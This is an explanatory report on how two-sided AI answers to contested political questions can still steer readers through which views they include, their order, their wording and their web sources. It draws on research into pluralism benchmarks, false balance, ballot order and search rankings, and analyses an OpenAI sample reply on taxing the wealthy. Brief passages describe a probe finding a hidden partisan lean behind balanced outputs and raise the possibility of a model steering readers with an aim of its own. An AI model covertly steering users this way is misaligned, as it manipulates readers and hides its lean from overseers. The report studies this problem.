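# How balanced AI answers can still steer readers: selection, order and emphasis

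## What can still steer a reader when an AI answer gives both sides?

People now ask AI assistants about issues that deeply divide the public, such as whether abortion should be legal, whether a city should move police money to social services, and whether the rich should pay more tax. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wants its models by default to set out the competing views and let the reader decide. A *balanced answer* presents more than one view on a contested question and endorses none.

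Writing an answer that gives both sides still involves four choices. *Selection* is the choice of which views, arguments, facts and sources to include. *Order* is the sequence in which views appear, including which comes last. *Emphasis* covers the length, detail, wording and confidence given to each view. *Argument strength* is how convincing readers find the arguments, which can differ from how sound they are. *Residual steering* occurs when these choices consistently favour one view across many answers that endorse none, and readers move towards that view as a result, whether or not anyone intends it.

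### Why the choices remain

Even when an AI assistant offers no opinions, makes no false claims and never refuses a question, its answer has room for only a small part of what is true and relevant about a contested policy. Suppose there are six respectable arguments on each side and room for three from each. There are 20 ways to choose three arguments from six, so there are 20 × 20 = 400 possible selections, and 800 possible answers if either side can go first. All 800 are accurate and none takes a side, so fact-checking can't determine which one to give. Differences in wording add still more possibilities.

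*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to their users' politics, flags four ways a response can favour one side. An answer that presents several views and endorses none should avoid two of them, which are treating one position as the only defensible one and making moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. But it can still favour one side in the other two ways, by omitting the other side's facts or arguments or by hedging the other side's claims more heavily.

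An answer that gives both sides equal space can still steer a reader through the order of the sides and the choice of arguments. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) built balanced answers on 20 divisive American issues, including taxes on the wealthy. They had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, write a separate argument for each side and then merge the two into four paragraphs of at most 150 words in total: an opening, one paragraph per side at equal length, and a close that took no side. They regenerated any answer whose two sides filled different numbers of lines, and they put the "for" side first on exactly half of the questions. These steps equalized length, but they balanced order only across the whole set, because anyone reading a single answer still meets one side first. They also didn't control which arguments GPT-5.4 picked or which ones remained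 after trimming. Stray and colleagues warned that people on one side might find the arguments chosen for them weaker. They also concede that an issue may have more than two major positions and that people dispute who counts as a "side".

Wording can also steer a reader. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques by which a text can lean without openly stating an opinion, many of which need only true statements. One example concerns a speech that was well received and contained controversial claims. A writer can put the applause in a "while" clause and end on the controversy, or do the reverse, which changes the connotation but not the facts. The paper's tests used matched one-sided requests (argue that gun control is good, argue that Second Amendment rights are good), so this report uses the list only to name techniques,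 not as evidence about balanced answers.

### OpenAI's answer on taxing the wealthy

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published statement of how its models should behave, includes a sample reply to the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" OpenAI marks the reply as compliant and comments that it acknowledges the benefits of higher taxes and presents counterarguments about economic impact. The reply illustrates a rule and is not a record of a real ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. The wording comes from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, but apart from unspecified small edits, the listed changes concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers.

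The reply runs to 135 words. A first paragraph of 54 words makes the case for higher taxes. A second, of 64 words, starts with "However" and makes the case against. A neutral close of 17 words names what a decision has to balance: revenue, economic impact, and values about fairness and efficiency. The six sentences of argument look like this:

| Side | Claim | Words | Attributed to | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
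| For | Revenue for public services | 17 | no one | "can" |
| For | Better quality of life, especially on lower incomes | 20 | no one | "can" |
| For | Fairness, since the wealthy can afford more | 17 | "Some proponents" | "believe" |
| Against | Unintended economic consequences | 11 | no one | "may" |
| Against | Less investment, growth and innovation | 18 | "Opponents" | "suggest", "could" |
| Against | Tax havens, relocation and capital flight | 35 | no one | "may", "potentially" |

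Each side has three sentences, one of them with an attribution, but the verbs differ. A tax rise "can" bring revenue and better lives, whereas on the other side consequences "may" follow and investment "could" suffer. This wording expresses slightly more confidence in the case for the tax. The gap is small because "can" is also a hedge, and the quality-of-life claim depends on governments spending the money effectively.

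Length and position favour the opponents. Their case is ten words longer, nearly a fifth more, and comes last before the neutral close. Its final sentence is the longest in the reply and follows a chain from higher tax burdens through havens and relocation to capital flight and harm at home. No sentence on the other side is as detailed. The "However" is what Phan and colleagues call undercutting by conjunction, which in their scheme favours whatever follows the conjunction. Whether capital flight deserves that much space is contested. Roosevelt Forward's *The Rich Don’t Flee, They Bluff*, an advocacy piece, treats it as a fear that dominates tax debates, and disputes that the rich really leave.

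The reply also omits arguments from both sides. Opponents of such taxes often appeal to property rights, arguing that people own what they have lawfully acquired and that the state may not take more of it merely because the money would be useful. Others appeal to desert, the idea that people have earned the rewards of their work and risk. The reply includes neither argument, nor the point that the rich already pay a large share of total taxes. On the other side, it omits the arguments that an extra dollar matters less to a billionaire than to a poor family and that concentrated wealth buys political influence. It also leaves out positions between the two camps, such as closing loopholes while leaving rates alone.

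These gaps are uneven because the case for the tax includes a moral argument about fairness, while the case against it is only economic. A libertarian who would think the tax wrong even if it didn't reduce investment won't find that view in the answer. By the time readers reach the closing line about fairness, they have seen a fairness argument only for the tax.

The firmer verbs and the moral argument favour raising taxes, but the opponents get more space, more detail and the last word. It is hard to say which side these features favour overall, because nobody can tell from the text how much each one sways readers, if at all.

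### Three rewrites

Small edits produce other replies that look just as balanced. The simplest edit reverses the order, putting the opponents' paragraph first and moving "However" to the start of the case for the tax. The case for the tax is then 55 words long and the case against it is 63. The reply keeps every claim, hedge and attribution, but the last argument before the close is now that the wealthy have a greater ability to contribute, instead of capital flight.

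An editor could instead keep the original order and shorten one side. The case against might become "However, opponents suggest that raising taxes could discourage investment and slow growth. Some wealthy people may also move their money to countries where taxes are lower." That is 26 words against 54. The two main objections remain, but the point about innovation and the closing point about harm to the domestic economy are gone, so cutting for length soon becomes selection too. The editor could reasonably defend the cut under the principle of *due weight*, which gives a view space in proportion to its support and not automatically an equal share. Someone who thought the evidence for capital flight was thin could say that the longer version was distorted by *false balance*, which means presenting two sides as comparable when evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one.

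A less visible edit keeps the length and order but replaces the best argument for the tax, the revenue, with one about public mood. The reply would then open: "Increasing taxes on the wealthy can show other taxpayers that everyone takes part in funding the state. By making a visible gesture, governments can improve public mood, particularly among people who follow budget announcements in the news." The fairness sentence follows as before, and the paragraph still has 54 words, three sentences, two uses of "can" and one attribution. An auditor who counted words and looked for opinions would find nothing to object to. Most readers would presumably find public mood a poorer reason than hospitals and schools, but a researcher would have to check that with some readers before using this version in a study.

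Whether any of these versions changes what anybody thinks about tax is a separate matter, which no amount of close reading can settle.

### Slant, effect and intention

Complaints that a chatbot is "biased" often mix three claims that need different evidence. A *slant* is a lean in the text towards one side, as rated by people or another model. An *effect* is a change in the reader, such as stronger support for the tax than they would have had without reading the answer. An *intention* belongs to whoever or whatever produced the text, such as a developer who wanted readers to reach a particular conclusion, or perhaps a model with an aim of its own.

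An answer can change a reader's mind without being slanted. Someone who has never heard of capital flight may turn against the tax after learning about it from a completely fair answer. Stray and colleagues note that an assistant that never persuaded anyone would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. A slanted answer may also have no effect on readers who skim it or who made up their minds years ago.

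Readers' complaints are also an imperfect guide to slant. Psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against their own side. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the balanced answers earned average approval of 0.68 from the conservative side and 0.69 from the liberal side, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a good sign that both sides found the answers acceptable, but approval doesn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

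When an AI answer steers readers, it is hard to show that anyone intended it to, though this is easy to assume. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written accounts of two twentieth-century events, one of them the Seattle General Strike of 1919. In AlphaGalileo's news release *AI's hidden bias*, senior author Daniel Karell says that a chatbot's historical facts can influence opinions even when they are accurate and nobody has prompted the chatbot to persuade. He calls the effects modest. The texts tested were narratives rather than two-sided answers.

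A model's internal lean may not show up in its answers either. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes testing a language model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The partisan scores clustered near 0.169, almost all on the Republican side of the probe's dividing line, yet the written responses were balanced and did not lean right. Such a score is also not the same as an intention in the ordinary sense.

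The features of the taxes reply have innocent explanations. The case for raising taxes may come first only because the question was about raising them. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda", but a model can habitually arrange its answers in a certain way without having an agenda. Phan and colleagues add that each technique on their list can be defensible in a single response and show bias only across many. One reply therefore cannot establish that answers giving both sides still steer readers. That would take many answers, to see whether a slant recurs, and many readers, to see whether it influences them.

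### How researchers measure an effect

The standard tool is a *randomised experiment*. To learn whether order matters in the taxes reply, a researcher would recruit a few thousand people and randomly assign each to read the original or the reversed version. Everyone would then rate their support for higher taxes on the wealthy, say from 0 to 100. If people chose which version to read, the two groups might differ from the start. Random assignment makes the groups roughly similar in politics, occupation and mood, so a gap in average support too large to be chance must come from the text.

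The reversed version makes the same claims as the original, so the gap between them measures the effect of order. Researchers often use a *control text* instead, which lacks whatever they want to test. If the control text were about gardening, the gap would reflect every effect of the taxes reply on its readers, including what they learned from it, so it couldn't show whether order mattered.

The size of the gap is the *effect size*, which researchers may give in scale points or percentage points. To compare studies that use different scales, they divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation on the 0–100 scale is 25 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move the average reader from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of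 the comparison group. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader from the group with higher support would have the higher score about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Hardly anyone would notice a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in their own views, but on a question that divides the public evenly, it amounts to roughly four percentage points of support. An experiment needs about 1,570 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift this small at the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a study of 200 people that finds no effect does not rule one out.

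## How do the views left out change what readers conclude?

When an AI assistant answers a contested question, it includes only some of the positions, a few of the possible arguments for each and, if it searches the web, material from a few of the relevant pages. A reader who doesn't already know the debate can't easily tell what is missing. Most research on selection has looked at what AI systems write. The experiments on readers described below are older and used news articles and expert comments, so they don't show how large the effects are in AI answers.

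### The missing third position

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on how models handle disagreement, gives the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. It lists three positions: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access. Suppose a chatbot answered, "Supporters say car-free streets cut pollution and make walking safer. Opponents say they shut out people who can't walk far."

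A reader whose mother uses a wheelchair could well conclude that she has to oppose the plan. If the answer had mentioned exemptions, she could have supported the plan and asked for an exemption for disabled drivers. The two-sided format leaves out this middle position and presents its best argument as a reason to oppose any expansion.

Giving each side one sentence can also mislead readers about how opinion divides. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical city, 50% of people want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. So 80% want some expansion, but an answer in this format makes opinion look evenly split.

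Two answers can also present the same positions but give different arguments for them. Opponents of car-free streets may worry about disabled people, lost trade or traffic pushed into neighbouring streets, and a reader who dismisses one of these worries may share another. OpenAI's sample reply on taxing the wealthy left out arguments in this way, giving only economic ones against the tax.

### How much of the range of opinion models cover

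An answer is *Overton pluralistic* if it contains every reasonable view on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas people treat as acceptable in public debate. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as one of three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. The other two are to adopt a particular perspective on request and to give answers whose distribution over many samples matches the distribution of opinion in a population. The roadmap counts a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

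Alignment is the training and prompting that turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that an aligned model tends to give one longer answer containing information that the raw model would have spread over several. Someone who asks only once therefore already sees more views than the raw model would have shown them.

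Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the roadmap's definition into a score. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, a sample representative by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each person three of 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own view and then rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each answer represented it. They also voted on whether they agreed with at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers used these votes to sort people into groups with distinct viewpoints. An answer covered a viewpoint if the people in that group gave it an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The score for one question is then:

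coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

One question asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The question offers two options, but the participants' votes produced six viewpoints. About 61% wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% accepted some regulation while affirming gun rights. An answer that covered only these two viewpoints would score 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The researchers also calculate a score that weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it, which would give the same answer about 0.66. Choosing between the two scores means deciding whether a view held by 5% of people should count as much as the majority's, which is the problem that the principle of due weight addresses.

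The eight models had OvertonScores between 0.35 and 0.41, and their weighted scores averaged 0.48. They scored lower on the 15 explicitly political questions, between 0.22 and 0.36. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers covered it, the score rose only to 0.69. On an average question, then, nearly a third of the viewpoints were not well represented in any answer.

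The score mixes selection with emphasis, so it does not show that the models leave out 60% of views. People may find their view in an answer and still give the answer a 3 because their view got one sentence or because the answer went on to argue against it. The score also covers answers that take a side, such as one on carbon emissions from OpenAI's o4-mini that represented only the majority view in favour of regulation. The models are several generations old. People rated only whether an answer represented them, so the ratings do not measure whether it changed their minds.

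The study also compared coverage with political slant. In earlier research, people had judged which of two answers leaned further towards one party, and their judgments ranked o4-mini as the second most slanted model. On a subset of the same questions and answers, it had the best coverage of the eight models. Less slanted answers tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage. This evidence is weak because it rests on 15 questions, but it fits the car-free streets example, where an answer could be perfectly neutral between two camps and leave out everyone else's views.

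Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, but their test replaced one model's human ratings at a time and kept the real ratings for the other seven. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Gemini ranked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it seventh. I would not rely on Gemini's predictions to determine which model covers the most views.

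A newer benchmark, PluralEval, compares AI answers with opinions from online discussions. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into single opinions and grouped matching ones. A language model then checked how many of these groups an answer expressed. Answers covered fewer groups when the user had revealed a belief, as they shifted towards opinions that agreed with it. Two people who ask the same question may therefore miss different views, and each is more likely to miss those they don't already hold.

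A peer reviewer objected that PluralEval mostly treats rare opinions the same as common ones and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues replied that they would describe their results as specific to Reddit.

Neither benchmark does much to show which views are missing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticizes Overton studies in general for measuring how much of a range an answer covers without discussing which topics it excludes. There are also few such studies. Only four of the 29 papers that met the strictest criteria in Wu and Bodhwani's survey assessed Overton pluralism, and none did so separately by country or social group.

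### When an extra view misleads

A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with *validity*, the share of views in an answer that people support or regard as defensible. Suppose an answer on car-free streets gives all three supported positions and adds a fourth, that the scheme is a secret plan to lock residents into their neighbourhoods. If nobody in the reference group supports that claim, coverage is 3 ÷ 3 and validity is 3 ÷ 4. The two-sided answer leaves out one supported position, so its coverage is 2 ÷ 3 and its validity is 2 ÷ 2.

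A view that many people hold but nearly all experts reject is harder to handle. Under the second half of the roadmap's definition, a false claim about vaccines would count as reasonable if enough people believed it. Experiments on false balance show the possible effects of presenting such a claim alongside the expert view.

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. The first presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, the second only claims against a link, the third only claims for one, and the fourth was about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. A statistical analysis suggested that this belief about experts explained their lower certainty, but that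 finding is less secure because the researchers randomised the articles and not the belief.

The same experiment also tested omission. One article presented only the claims against a link, and in this case leaving out the other side of the public controversy gave readers a more accurate picture of the science. So selection can change what readers conclude, but including more views doesn't always inform them better.

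The obvious remedy is to include the fringe view and say how few experts hold it. Koehler tested whether this works when readers have the exact numbers (*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, 2016). In his first set of experiments, people saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received. Critics had largely praised five of the films and were lukewarm or split about the rest. Some participants also read quotes from the most positive and most negative reviews, with labels explaining how Koehler had picked them. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score on a review website, from 0 to 100.

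The quotes added little information to the counts, but they led people to rate the two kinds of film closer together. In the third experiment, people who saw only the counts rated the acclaimed films 35.1 points above the others on average, compared with 30.5 points for people who also read the conflicting quotes. The effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The largest came from the experiment that made people rate each quote first, which suggests that the effect grows as readers pay more attention to individual comments. Koehler excluded people whose ratings barely separated the two kinds of film. This was an odd choice, since he was measuring that separation, but it probably made the effect look smaller.

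His next experiment used real economists' opinions and 393 participants. Each person read about one of four issues and saw what percentage of a panel of economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel largely agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, with 93% agreeing and 2% disagreeing. It was split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing and 36% disagreeing. In half of the conditions, participants also read one comment from an economist on each side.

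People who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists, almost entirely on issues where the economists did agree. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement on those issues to guide government policy. The effect was modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The result was not statistically significant by itself on one of the three measures of agreement, which asked how many of another 20 economists would agree with the statement.

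Koehler offers several possible explanations. People may fail to discount a comment even when they know someone picked it for being unusual. In an older experiment, people who watched an interview with a prison guard they knew to be exceptionally cruel still drew conclusions about prison guards in general. Conflict between two experts may also make readers less sure about everything. Or readers may divide opinion into two camps and move towards assuming that each camp holds half of it.

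If the two-camps explanation is right, it applies to missing positions as well as fringe ones. Readers of the two-sided answer on car-free streets would tend to overestimate support for keeping current access, which is only 20% in the hypothetical city, and they would have no reason to think of the people who want exemptions. Koehler didn't test this, and his experiments measured readers' beliefs about experts' opinions, not the readers' own opinions.

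Other research on false balance is less consistent. Koehler describes a 2004 study in which a dissenting expert's comment had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed, and a 2012 study in which conflicting news articles increased uncertainty on one issue and reduced it on another. There is some evidence that clearly stating the expert consensus weakens the effect of false balance, even if it doesn't remove it. Northwestern University's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which readers gave climate change deniers less weight after reading a statement emphasising the consensus.

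All of these studies used questions on which researchers could count how many experts held each view. Many contested questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, depend largely on values, so there may be no expert consensus for an answer to distort. On those questions, leaving out a position that people hold seems a more serious risk than including one too many.

### Which sources an answer draws on

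An assistant that searches the web relies on the pages its search tool returns, so the choice of sources can limit which views and arguments are available to it before the model writes anything. The evidence here covers only what the model writes.

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, through several systems, including ordinary Google search, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries that often appear above the search results) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search. They then compared the 100 websites that each system cited most. GPT-4o-mini's list overlapped 25% with the list from ordinary Google search and 24% with the list from AI Overviews. The overlap is the number of shared sites divided by the total number of different sites on the two lists, so 25% means that about 40 of the 100 sites were the same.

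The systems also drew on different kinds of sources. Social media and forums supplied 13.4% of the citations in ordinary Google results, 8.5% in AI Overviews and 0.1% in GPT-4o-mini's answers. Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3% of GPT-4o-mini's citations, compared with about 10% for each Google system. GPT-4o-mini cited a median of three sources per answer, while a page of ordinary Google results has nine or ten.

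A system that cites a page may still use very little of it. Huang and colleagues broke a sample of the summaries into single factual claims and used a classifier to estimate how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, forums and social media scored 22 percentage points below the average for the sources cited on the same query, while Wikipedia scored 5 points above it. A reader who sees Reddit in the list of sources may therefore assume that ordinary people's experiences shaped the summary more than they did. Short pages also scored lower, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers averaged over all the passages on a page instead of using only the best-matching passage.

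The study also found that tentative words such as "maybe" were 40% rarer in GPT-4o-mini's answers when it searched the web than when it didn't, and 60% rarer in AI Overviews than in the version without search. The abstract says that confident language remained, but the paper's own figures show that words expressing certainty also became less common, by 30% and 50% respectively.

These findings don't show a political slant. The queries date from around 2018 and mostly seek information, and the researchers didn't measure ideology or effects on users. They also didn't judge whether a neglected source deserved more space, and a forum post, for example, may add nothing to what an encyclopedia already covers.

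*Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026), a news article from Stanford's international studies institute (FSI), describes an experiment that the researchers Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki ran during Japan's general election of February 2026. They created 36,300 fictional voter profiles and asked five models with web search, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, to recommend a party for each. When a profile had left-leaning policy positions, all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held broadly similar positions.

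Hall and Miyazaki traced this to the pages the models could access. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, Akahata, on an open website, while Japan's major news outlets block AI companies' crawlers over copyright concerns. The party's website and newspaper were among the sources the models cited most, and the models treated the newspaper's articles as ordinary journalism.

The explanation is plausible but not proven, because citations can't show what the models would have recommended if they had been able to read the major newspapers. The researchers found more direct evidence that sources matter when they added a search of posts on X, which made the recommendations lean further left. The experiment involved no real voters, and recommending a party is a different task from setting out several views. But a balanced answer could have the same problem if it gave every party a paragraph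 of equal length and took all its information from one party's newspaper.

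## Does it matter which side comes first?

Two AI answers can include the same views, arguments and sources but present the sides in a different order. Psychologists call the advantage of coming first a *primacy effect* and the advantage of coming last a *recency effect*. No published experiment appears to have swapped the two sides within a chatbot's answer and measured what readers then thought. The available evidence comes mostly from persuasion experiments, elections and search engines, and it applies only partly to AI answers.

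### Delay and attention

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". He gave people arguments for one side and then the other, and found that whichever side came first had more influence on their final position. Later researchers could not confirm this as a general law. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies in the tradition of the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland also found an advantage for the first side, but others found one for the second, and some found neither.

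Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed in 1959 that timing could explain some of the disagreement. As LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes, they edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so that all the material for the plaintiff formed one block, separate from the material for the defence. They varied which block came first, whether a week passed between the blocks, and whether another week passed before people gave their judgement. The entry on the *recency effect* at Changing Minds, a website about persuasion, summarises the two conditions in which order mattered, which are the middle rows here:

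| Gap between the two sides | Gap before the judgement | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | One week | First |
| One week | None | Last |
| One week | One week | Neither |

The usual explanation is forgetting. When people hear the second side a week after the first, their memory of the first has faded while the second is still fresh. If they hear both sides together and decide a week later, both have faded about equally, and the first side keeps any advantage it gained from shaping their initial impression.

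An AI answer presents its two sides seconds apart, so only the top two rows apply. They suggest that order would make little difference to a reader who forms an opinion immediately, but that the first side might benefit if the reader asks about a ballot measure and votes a week later. Both inferences are tentative because they rest on one experiment with long court transcripts.

The effect of order also depends on how carefully people read. *Message Order Effects in Persuasion* (Haugtvedt and Wegener, 1994) reports two experiments that varied the order of two opposing messages and how relevant the topic was to the people reading them. The first message had more influence on readers' final judgement when conditions encouraged careful thought, and the second had more when readers thought less about the messages. One plausible reason is that careful readers form an opinion early and then argue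 with whatever contradicts it, while less careful readers rely on what they read most recently.

If this holds for AI answers, the same reply could move a careful reader towards the side presented first and a careless reader towards the one presented last. An experiment that averaged over all participants might then find no effect of order, even though order had influenced many of them.

### Ballots

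Elections offer far larger samples than laboratory experiments, and some officials vary the order of candidates' names on the ballot. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, studied 118 races in three Ohio counties in 1992. Officials rotated the names from precinct to precinct, so each candidate came first in some and last in others. The rotation wasn't truly random, but the groups of precincts with different orders had similar turnout and, in the one county with suitable census data, similar populations.

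Order made a statistically significant difference in 57 of the races. It nearly always helped the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. The effect was stronger in races with no party labels, little news coverage or no incumbent. In Franklin County, for example, being listed first added about 5 points in two races for the Ohio Supreme Court. In that year's presidential race, the difference between being listed first and last was under half a point for both Bill Clinton and George H. W. Bush in all three counties, and it was never statistically significant.

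Miller and Krosnick suggest that voters look for reasons to support each candidate and think less about each name as they go down the list. Some who know nothing about a race may settle for the first name. Miller and Krosnick add in a footnote that people who hear a list of options, instead of reading it, tend strongly to choose the last one. This could matter for voice assistants, although choosing from a list is different from weighing two arguments.

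California provides a cleaner test because it picks the order by lottery. Officials draw the letters of the alphabet from a container to set the order of names in the first of 80 districts, then move the top name to the bottom in each successive district. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this procedure to study 473 candidates in statewide races between 1978 and 2002. The table gives the average gain from being first, compared with all other positions, in percentage points:

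| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Minor parties | 0.16 to 0.56 | 0.40 to 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

In a general election, most voters can choose by party label, and order has no detectable effect on the major parties. In a primary, every candidate on a party's list has the same label, so order matters more. Ho and Imai estimate that a different order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primary races they examined. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard examined more than 29,000 local elections in California for *Alphabet Soup* (2025) and found that candidates there also received more votes when listed first.

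Ho and Imai also explain why an earlier study found a much larger effect. That study estimated that being listed first instead of last on California ballots in 2000 gave George W. Bush an extra 9.5 points. But each election has only one lottery draw, and by chance the districts that listed Bush nearer the top also had more registered Republicans. Party registration, which ballot order couldn't have influenced, showed almost the same pattern as the votes. Comparing first place with all other places, instead of only with last place, reduced the estimate to about one point, which was not statistically significant.

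### Search rankings

The largest claims about order come from research on search engines. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 participants. Three had 102 participants each in San Diego, and a fourth had 2,100 from across the United States. The Americans in these four experiments answered questions about an Australian election they knew little about. The fifth involved 2,150 voters in India during the 2014 general election.

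Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, said who they would vote for, researched the candidates on a mock search engine and then voted again. In the Australian experiments, everyone could read the same 30 web pages, but some saw the pages favouring one candidate listed first, and others saw those favouring the other candidate first. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

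This figure depends on a measure they call *vote manipulation power*. It takes the people who saw a biased ranking and counts how many supported the candidate favoured by their own ranking, before the search (*x*) and after it (*x′*):

vote manipulation power = (*x′* − *x*) ÷ *x*

In the first San Diego experiment, for example, support for candidate A rose from 8 to 22 among the 34 people whose ranking favoured A, and support for candidate B rose from 23 to 24 among the 34 whose ranking favoured B. So *x* is 31, *x′* is 46, and the vote manipulation power is 15 ÷ 31, or 48%. But the net change was only 15 people out of 68, or 22%.

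Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that the measure adds the effects of opposite manipulations, although a real search engine could favour only one candidate at a time. In the San Diego example, 48% is a poor estimate of either ranking's effect, because one ranking gained 14 votes for the candidate it favoured and the other gained only 1. With three candidates, the measure can exceed 100%.

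The Indian experiment is more realistic because the participants were voting in that election and knew the candidates. Its vote manipulation power was 10.6%. Zweig calculated that the rankings moved 2% to 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. Epstein and Robertson reached roughly 20% only by leaving out people who had moved away from the candidate their ranking favoured. They also reported shifts as high as 80% in some demographic groups, but they checked many subgroups, and one could have had an extreme result by chance.

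A follow-up by Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested ways to reduce the effect. The 3,600 participants, most of them American, had up to 15 minutes to research David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election. Without a warning, vote manipulation power was 39.0%. A banner saying which candidate the ranking favoured reduced it to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result reduced it to 13.8%. With two candidates and equal-sized groups, the net share of people who move is about half the vote manipulation power, so these figures mean roughly 20, 11 and 7 people in every 100.

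Other participants saw results that alternated between the two candidates. Epstein and colleagues report that this prevented the effect altogether. The comparison is slightly uneven because an alternating list favours neither candidate, so they tracked the change in votes for Miliband instead. Still, the result suggests that grouping all of one side's material at the top influences readers more than putting only that side's best page first.

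Noticing the bias did not protect people from it. Among participants who received no warning, only 8.1% showed signs of having noticed the bias, and their votes shifted further towards the favoured candidate than those of the rest of that group. Some of them may have taken the ranking as evidence that this candidate was better, but the experiment can't confirm that.

Epstein's group has since tested the effect on topics other than elections. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports those tests and cites 15 earlier publications as full or partial replications. One experiment in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, published in 2022, repeated the basic design and found a vote manipulation power of 44.1%. Such replications make it more likely that the effect is real, but Zweig's objection still applies to any that use the same measure.

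### From a ranked list to a short answer

Much of the search effect may come from selection. In the 2017 experiments, clicks and reading time fell steeply further down the list. In the answer-bot experiment, participants shown an ordinary list opened about four results on average. If the first 15 results all favour Cameron, someone who opens the top four reads only one side. When labels showed that the lean switched at the sixteenth result, people spent more time on the pages around that point, and the shift in votes was smaller.

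Readers are less likely to miss a side when an AI answer is short. Most people could read both cases in OpenAI's sample reply on taxing the wealthy in under a minute. The evidence from search results is more relevant to long answers. If the case for a policy fills the first screen and the case against it fills the second, a reader who stops early sees only the first case.

Ballots also differ from AI answers in that voters choose from a list of names without arguments, so someone who knows nothing about a race has little to go on besides position. An AI answer gives reasons, and its reader doesn't have to choose a side. The ballot studies therefore give more cause for concern about AI answers on an obscure local measure than on abortion, where most people already have an opinion. They don't provide a number that can be applied to AI answers.

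The persuasion experiments are the closest match to balanced AI answers because their participants received a substantial case for each side. But their results conflict on whether it is better to go first or second, and their messages were often much longer than a paragraph in a chatbot's reply. In many AI answers, the second side also opens with "However" and responds to the first, so swapping the paragraphs can change which side appears to be rebutting the other.

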